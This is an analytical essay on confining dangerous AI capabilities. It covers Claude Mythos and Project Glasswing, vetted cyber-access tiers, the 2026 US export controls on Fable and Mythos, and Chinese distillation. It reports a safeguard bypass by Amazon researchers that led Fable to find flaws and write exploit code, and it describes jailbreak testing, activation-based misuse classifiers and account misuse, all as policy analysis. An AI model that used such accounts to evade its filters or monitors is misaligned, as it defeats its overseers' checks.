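Governments have also used force. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be operating. On 12 June Iran had declared another plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

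Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites or explained what happened to its highly enriched uranium, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). The strikes reduced Iran's ability to enrich more uranium, but they also left outsiders knowing less about the uranium it already had. A few hundred kilograms of uranium is much easier to hide than a large enrichment plant.

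### AI chips as centrifuges

Several proposals for governing AI compare its hardware to an enrichment plant. In this analogy, a chip corresponds to a centrifuge, a data centre to the plant, and a trained model to the enriched uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that chips, like uranium, are a key input that is hard to produce and that governments could regulate. It envisages an international AI agency, backed by an agreement among the countries that control the supply of chips.

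In some ways AI hardware looks easier to control than enrichment equipment. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Each of the goods with both civilian and nuclear uses that the Nuclear Suppliers Group monitors has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Large data centres are also hard to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* gives the example of a 960-megawatt Amazon campus beside a nuclear power station. That is nearly 30,000 times the power a modern centrifuge plant would need to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year.

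The comparison is much weaker once somebody has trained the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive and can be copied without using up the original. A country that steals enough enriched uranium for one bomb can make only one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the view that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Leaked centrifuge drawings are a poor parallel because the buyer still has to build the plant, as Iran found, while someone with leaked weights can skip training.

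Chips also have many ordinary uses. The same AI chips that can train a dangerous model can forecast the weather or recommend videos, and these uses look much alike from outside the building. At an enrichment plant, an inspector can take a sample and measure how much uranium-235 it contains. Chips are not radioactive, so a border guard can't find them with a radiation detector. AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China as evidence that some chips get past even tight controls.

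*The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests that chips could keep automatic logs for inspectors, much as nuclear plants keep operating records. That would help if the logs were hard to fake and showed enough to identify forbidden training without exposing trade secrets. The IAEA had decades to develop its inspection methods. Mauricio Baker, whose work *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews, thinks governments could make verification manageable for AI if they focused on hardware and developed the methods early.

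The restriction on enrichment also had a fixed target. Weapons designers wanted uranium enriched to about 90% in 1945 and want the same today, even though centrifuges have made it cheaper to produce. An AI agency would lack this advantage because computing costs are falling, as Toner describes.

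## Claude Mythos and access for vetted defenders

Governments imposed most of the older restrictions, but DNA suppliers were screening orders before any official asked them to. The restriction on Claude Mythos also began with its developer, in April 2026.

### The first list

On 7 April Anthropic announced a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit security flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company did not plan to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model would go to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

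Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw.

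Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model could be used for cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their own defences. Anthropic also expected other developers to develop equally capable models soon. It offered the participants up to $100 million of free use to get the repairs started.

The choice of partners fits IAPS's advice to favour defenders on whom many others depend.

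### Uninvited users

A handful of unauthorized users in a private online forum got access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced and kept using it regularly, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Bloomberg relied on documents and one anonymous source and published the story two weeks after the launch.

The list has only fifty organisations, but organisations of that size can have many thousands of employees and contractors. A developer can still cut off such users once it finds them, which it could not do if they had stolen the weights.

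Anthropic's later rules make this kind of access harder to keep, whether or not the April incident prompted them. Organisations that joined in June had to meet security requirements first. Since October, approved customers have had to replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days, so a stolen key stops working within a week.

### Ten thousand flaws and too few people to fix them

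According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser. That was more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, though Mozilla may also have looked harder the second time.

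Anthropic did not say how many of the partners' flaws had been fixed in total, but it published more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
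| Reported to the people who maintain the software (some without a check) | About 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The maintainers had therefore patched about 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. Anthropic pointed out that most were still within the usual 90 days for a fix, and that it might have missed some unannounced patches. It also conceded that maintainers, many of them volunteers, were overloaded. Some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

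Companies fixed their own code faster. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans code and suggests repairs, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, so a good deal of repair work did not need the confined model.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, noted that almost nothing had been patched, found the data suspicious and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

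The secrecy is easier to defend than the lack of patches. Publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, and security researchers normally wait until 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch, to release details. For many of the flaws, Anthropic published a digital fingerprint of its findings so that outsiders can later confirm it had them in April. But a fingerprint cannot show how serious a flaw is, so people had to take the totals on trust for the time being.

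The strongest outside evidence that Mythos was better than other models concerns its ability to carry out attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. Anthropic said that public models could already find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and were worse than Mythos at exploiting them. This suggests that restricting Mythos withheld less than the announcement implied from people who only wanted to find flaws.

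A patch also protects only those who install it, and publishing it shows attackers where to look. Axios reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack for a Windows flaw that was already public. Three security organisations warned in a joint report that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, according to CyberScoop. The head start was most useful to companies like Mozilla, which had engineers ready to fix their own code.

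### Two hundred organisations, and then everyone

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the additions brought in industries with little presence on the first list, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. For most of the new organisations, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

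Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the newcomers. But SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had received access. SecurityWeek lists companies that announced their own membership, including BT, Hitachi and the industrial security firm Dragos.

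Organisations had been lobbying Anthropic for access for two months, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but it had approved about 200. It expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months.

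In the same announcement, Anthropic said that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a public release and knew of no other developer that did. One week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described its safeguards as robust enough. By then, the Mythos class of models had been closed to the public for 63 days.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, attributed the release to greater confidence in the safeguards. That is possible, since the company had been working on the safeguards for months and may have finished the final tests that week. Nolan also notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier. A company preparing to sell shares to the public has an obvious reason to want more than 200 customers for its best model.

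### One model with two sets of filters

Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for vetted customers on the same day as Fable 5. The two differ only in their *classifiers*, separate AI systems that check for misuse. SC Media describes a two-stage check. The first stage looks for signs of misuse in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. If that stage flags something, a classifier makes the final decision.

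Anthropic applied the filters to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and suspected distillation. Users get a notice when the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, responds instead. A user who asks for help with a spreadsheet does not trigger the filters and gets essentially the same performance as a Mythos customer.

At first, the biology filter caught most questions about biology. Anthropic justified this partly with a test on the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did, without being trained for the task. That skill would be useful both to a gene therapy company and to somebody designing a dangerous virus.

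Vetted access removed only some of the model's filters. Project Glasswing members could use Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity filters lifted. Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cybersecurity ones. A bank's security team has no need for virology, and lifting only the filters that a customer's work requires limits the damage if that customer turns out to be dishonest.

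The public version depends on people failing to trick its filters. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that would work on a wide range of forbidden requests, and found none, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic accepted that it probably couldn't prevent every universal jailbreak, and aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could catch people before they did much harm.

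To catch them, Anthropic began storing all traffic to Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from businesses. After customers complained, it developed a system that lets companies store the records themselves and runs automated checks on those records.

### From approved organisations to approved tasks

After US export controls interrupted access to both models in June, Anthropic resumed loosening Fable's filters. In August it changed the biology filter so that it fired 85% less often on harmless medical questions and elementary biology. Work that could serve both medicine and weapons, such as virology and toxicology, remained off limits, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic told scientists that month that professional biologists still had to use its Opus models.

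With the next version, in September, Anthropic began allowing all users to search for security flaws but not to write exploits for them, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. This and other improvements reduced interruptions by about 60% for programmers using Anthropic's coding tool. Requests for *penetration testing*, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission, still went to an Opus model.

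In April only chosen organisations could use Mythos to look for flaws. By September anyone could do this with Fable, and the restriction applied to writing exploits instead. This is a sensible place to draw the line, because defenders can often fix a flaw without exploiting it first. But an attacker can still find a flaw with Fable and write the exploit by hand or with another model, so the filter makes attacks more work but doesn't prevent them.

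Confining capabilities also means extending restrictions to ordinary models as they improve. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Opus 5.5, from the less powerful line of models, scored 67.6% on the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench with its safeguards off, while September's Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. A rule that restricted only Mythos models would already have missed an equally capable one. Anthropic's vetting now also covers certain Opus and Sonnet models.

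### The verification programmes

Since October, security professionals have applied through the Cyber Verification Program, and existing Glasswing members have moved to its top tier. Biologists apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. These two programmes are the way to get Mythos 5.2, released in November. It costs $8 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $40 per million it produces. This is the same price as the public version and less than a third of Mythos Preview's original price.

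Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
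| Specialized | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and flight software | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual needs a passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. For the Red Team tier, Anthropic wants evidence that attacking systems is the applicant's job. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation. A small firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide a recent client reference, contract or test report.

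This made access possible for people who had no obvious way to get it in April, such as a bug hunter who works alone. But a lone researcher can get only the lowest tier, however skilled they are. Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, are banned at every tier.

Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Mythos for clients needs a second approval. Its clients may receive the finished work but may not send requests to the model. Anthropic has also built Mythos into Claude Security. Both arrangements let more organisations benefit from the model without giving more people control of it.

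Access also still depended on nationality. The June expansion had reached more than 15 countries, but in September Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, so a hospital in Germany could not use it even for an approved task. Anthropic was working with the US government to widen access.

### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI began with broader access. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and on 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, it said it would expand the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with the roughly 40 organisations that were getting Mythos Preview.

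Applicants to OpenAI's basic tier photograph a government ID, and the identity-checking company Persona processes it, according to Willison (2026). Those who pass get OpenAI's ordinary models with fewer refusals on security questions. Users in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. Anthropic instead changes the filters around one model.

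OpenAI presented the difference as one of principle. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that access should depend on objective criteria and automated checks. But Willison noted that anyone who wanted the best tools still had to fill in a further application form, which someone at OpenAI presumably reviewed.

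The two companies have since become more alike. In August OpenAI divided its Daybreak security programme into Blue and Red tiers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. In November it released a stronger model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within limits set by researchers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a few approved customers could use it at first, because of fears that it could greatly aid cyberattacks. Anthropic, meanwhile, had opened its lowest tier to individuals.

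In both programmes the developer decides who gets access, although Anthropic reviews applications for its top tier together with the US government. Applicants rejected by Anthropic may reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. Neither Anthropic's programme rules nor OpenAI's April announcement mentions a way to appeal to anyone outside the company.

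Daniel Bernstein challenged the encryption rules in court as censorship, but that argument would be much harder to make against a private company that refuses a customer. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also hear complaints from defenders the companies turned away.

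## The US government's control of model releases in 2026

Anthropic itself chose which organisations could use Mythos when it launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. From June, the US government became much more involved in these decisions. It first invited developers to show it their models before release. Ten days later it applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, and by the end of the month OpenAI was limiting a new model to about 20 customers at the government's request.

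### The executive order of 2 June

Much of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, is about defending computers against AI-assisted attacks. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies to check software flaws and decide which to patch first. Agencies must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

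The part about new models sets out a procedure, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026):

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA uses it to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
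3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

As the order is worded, the 30 days come before trusted partners get the model, and there is no limit on how long those partners then have exclusive access. A developer that followed every step could therefore wait well over 30 days before selling the model to the public, though news reports often describe the 30 days as the wait before public release.

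Under a final clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Lawfare traces the clause to a dispute over an earlier draft, which had allowed the government 90 days. Some critics of the draft feared that a voluntary review would turn into mandatory licensing. On the day Trump signed the order, the law firm WilmerHale told clients that developers kept control over the timing of public release (WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*). Just Security argued that the government could not have imposed a licence anyway without a law authorising it, and the order cited none.

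OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the order. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order did not define "covered frontier model", and that the review would have gaps if a major developer declined to take part. Because the benchmark is classified, developers also have to ask the government whether a model is covered.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

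Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Officials had tested the model and approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited by Reuters (teiss, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

Then the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable in a way that bypassed its safeguards and led it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information on. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, would not confirm this to Congress in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's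 own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a particular export. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. BIS had sent such letters to the chip maker Nvidia, but this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

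Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries will get the item. Lutnick warned of that risk and named China and Russia, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But the licence requirement applied equally to Canadians and Russians, and Lutnick did not explain what an intelligence service would do with the models.

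The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, because the *deemed exports* rule treats giving them controlled technology as exporting it to their home countries. A German engineer working at Anthropic on a visa therefore needed a licence, just as a customer in Berlin did.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Americans lost access even though the order allowed them to use the models. Reddie notes that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

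Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. It did not cover Fable, the version designed for the public, so for the next few days nobody could use Fable, even though some organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. He cited a new BIS evaluation of the risk of diversion (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news'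 *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

### What other models could do

During the shutdown, Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable had done in the Amazon report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, all identified the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write code to exploit one of the flaws.

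Anthropic says it had deliberately set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small failure would not expose anything dangerous. It believes the Amazon technique unblocked only requests in this safety margin. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which stops the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests.

Anthropic obviously wanted its model back, and its test shows only that these particular results were available elsewhere. A similar trick might have unlocked something worse. Still, the outside evidence mostly supports the company. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook chief security officer who reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, said almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

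Kessler told Congress that the government's technical assessments come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers gave it little reason to think that Fable had been unusually easy to misuse.

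Four House members, two from each party, had asked Lutnick on 18 June whether unrestricted models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all to the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). The comparison matters because an order to one American company can't withhold a capability that an open-weight model already offers.

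### Whether an online answer is an export

Unlike foreigners who downloaded encryption programs in the 1990s, foreigners who use Fable don't get a copy of it. They get answers, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so it is doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely having potential access to technology is not one. Fable's users never see its weights, design or source code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on BIS's website in June. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests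 that its sponsors did not think BIS already had it.

The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could distil a model from its answers, so access may eventually transfer much of the capability. But the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled person can work back from it to something like the source code that programmers write. If the possibility of slow extraction does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make sharing a chatbot's answers one.

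I find this persuasive as a reading of the existing rules but less persuasive as an argument about risk. Anthropic itself has repeatedly warned that Chinese developers distil its models, which is a good reason for Congress to consider the bill.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another route, in which a model's individual answer would count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This might cover instructions for building a restricted device but would not cover help with a spreadsheet. Lutnick's restrictions, by contrast, had applied to entire models.

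The House members also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act. Kessler later said that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters do not require one.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)). The government backed down before a final ruling, as it did in Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules, which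 left the legal question open and the government free to try the same theory again.

### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly, but on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos, it offered only a limited preview to roughly 20 customers. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for the restriction. OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold, and that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default.

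OpenAI said in its announcement that it had shared the customers' names with the government. According to AsiaOne, it also said that only customers the administration had approved could use the model. The government seems to have approved the end of the preview too. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report from 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

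| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Everyone | Project Glasswing partners | No customers |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Listed US organisations | About 20 customers |
| 1–8 July | Everyone | Listed US organisations | Customers in the preview |
| After 8 July | Everyone | US organisations, with wider access under discussion | Everyone, once OpenAI launched it |

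Mythos stayed restricted even after Lutnick withdrew the export controls. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer the model to its foreign partners, but said it was still coordinating with the government on restoring their access.

In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cited a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of cybersecurity partners. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed.

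### A framework few people have read

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework Trump had ordered was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials discussed it with industry representatives the next day but did not plan to publish it.

Public knowledge of the framework comes from people who have seen it or heard about it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that developers can voluntarily submit closed models for review under agreed security terms, and that nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said the vetting would not apply to open-weight models.

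The exemption makes some sense, because a voluntary agreement with American companies would not bind Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who works on AI, told Axios that restricting the use of Chinese models was a separate fight. The administration had considered other tools, including a trade blacklist and an official warning against using Chinese models. But many of the best open models are Chinese, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, thought the exemption could help their developers. Those developers can release open models without a review, while an American developer of a closed model waits for one.

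Smaller American developers complained instead that the review framework was secret. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it published. The large companies had read the framework, but the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

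There was also confusion over who was on the list of trusted partners, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, which described membership as one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. A company left off an unpublished list may not know whether officials rejected it, overlooked it or have not yet considered it. By contrast, foreign buyers of strong encryption in 1998 could look up whether their country and sector qualified.

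In mid-October the framework was still secret, and Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with allied governments.

### Releases from September to December

The government's role in the autumn releases is harder to trace. The clearest sign is the joint review of applications for Anthropic's top cybersecurity tier. The public got Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, while only approved customers got Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber.

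These releases follow the pattern set in June, in which everyone can use a public model but only those on a list can use the riskiest capabilities. It isn't clear from the releases whether officials used their 30 days, asked for changes or held anything back. "Is informed" letters are private, so the government could have sent another without announcing it, although a shutdown as large as June's would be hard to miss.

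### Voluntary review or licensing

The government argues that these models create a real security risk and that it has to act on its own assessment. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump, blamed Anthropic for the scrutiny. He said that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and in effect announced a cyber weapon. Officials also maintain that taking part in the review is voluntary, and the order includes a statement that it creates no licence requirement.

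Kessler's testimony makes that harder to accept. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's procedure. HSF Kramer calls the review "not-so voluntary". Developers can decline the review, but they have seen what happened to Anthropic even though it had cooperated.

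The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank where Conner works, calls the result de facto licensing because the administration sets the standard, helps choose the early users and decides when the public gets the model. The center accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and it wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with disclosure and court review. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law.

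I think "licensing" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, though a formal licence would have given OpenAI more protection. Licence applicants can normally read the criteria and challenge a refusal. OpenAI received a government request with no published standard behind it, and had good reason to agree. The process was at least quick. The preview lasted 12 days, while India waited a year for a tentative agreement on a Cray supercomputer.

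### Nationality and approved lists

Nationality proved a poor basis for restricting access to a hosted model. A developer can close an account in seconds, but an ordinary account does not show its owner's citizenship. To enforce the June order without a shutdown, Anthropic would have had to check the citizenship of all its users, including Americans. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to allow it to collect this data. A second order might therefore be easier to obey.

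Even a perfect check would not have sorted users by risk. Legion's Canadian staff lost access, while an American criminal would have kept it. A foreign intelligence service could also pay an American to open an account.

The approved list worked better because the government could produce one within two weeks and Anthropic could enforce it by reopening particular accounts. The list also covered the foreign employees of approved organisations, so officials had already stopped relying on nationality for the people most likely to use Mythos and trusted employers to vet their staff instead.

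But a list excludes everyone the government has not yet considered. It can also leave foreign customers dependent on a decision in Washington that they cannot see or appeal. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the June measures as moving the question of access out of open politics. HSF Kramer advises companies to plan for suddenly losing an American model they depend on. For the tasks in the Amazon report, customers abroad could already use Kimi K2.7 instead.

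## How capabilities reach people outside the restriction

Kimi K2.7 comes from Moonshot AI, one of several Chinese companies that publish the weights of their best models. Once one of these models can do what a confined American model can do, confinement no longer keeps that capability from criminals or hostile governments.

A Chinese developer could match a restricted American model through its own research, or by training its model on the American model's answers. A capability can also leak when somebody misuses an approved account or steals the weights. Confinement makes some of these routes much harder and barely affects others.

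### Misused accounts and stolen weights

A short list of vetted customers gives intruders fewer accounts to borrow or steal, though a handful of uninvited users still got access to Mythos on its first day. After the developer closes an intruder's account, the intruder still has any exploits the model has already written.

Vetting matters because requests alone reveal little about the person making them. Tom Uren, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both available to the public, to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren argues that stricter safeguards won't achieve much because criminal hacking looks the same as authorised testing without knowing the user's intent. This is also a good argument for vetting, since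 a company that checks an applicant's employer and contracts learns some of the information that the requests don't contain.

Theft of the weights is worse, because the developer can't switch off a stolen copy. Limiting the number of customers does little to prevent theft, since the developer still has to store the weights somewhere. The limit may even make the weights a more tempting target, because outsiders can't buy access. Fable and Mythos differ only in the classifiers around them, so a thief who copied the weights behind the public version would have the confined one too.

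### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but it said the three developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. MiniMax held over 13 million of these, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. They mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding, reasoning and operating other software. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the company switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If Anthropic had limited the new model to approved sectors, MiniMax would have had to get through vetting before using it.

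The US government made broader accusations in September. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) said six Chinese companies had made distillation the core of their development, and that Moonshot had used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, its July flagship model. OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation at the end of the month, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

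Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3. When Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, first accused the company of distilling Fable, Moonshot employee Randy Xia joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness World Record, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Xia was counting from 1 July, when Fable returned after the export controls, to K3's launch on 15 July. Fable had also been on sale for three days in June, so Moonshot could have had access for about 18 days over five weeks. Eighteen days is far too short to build a frontier model from scratch, but probably long enough to collect Fable's answers for the final stages of training one.

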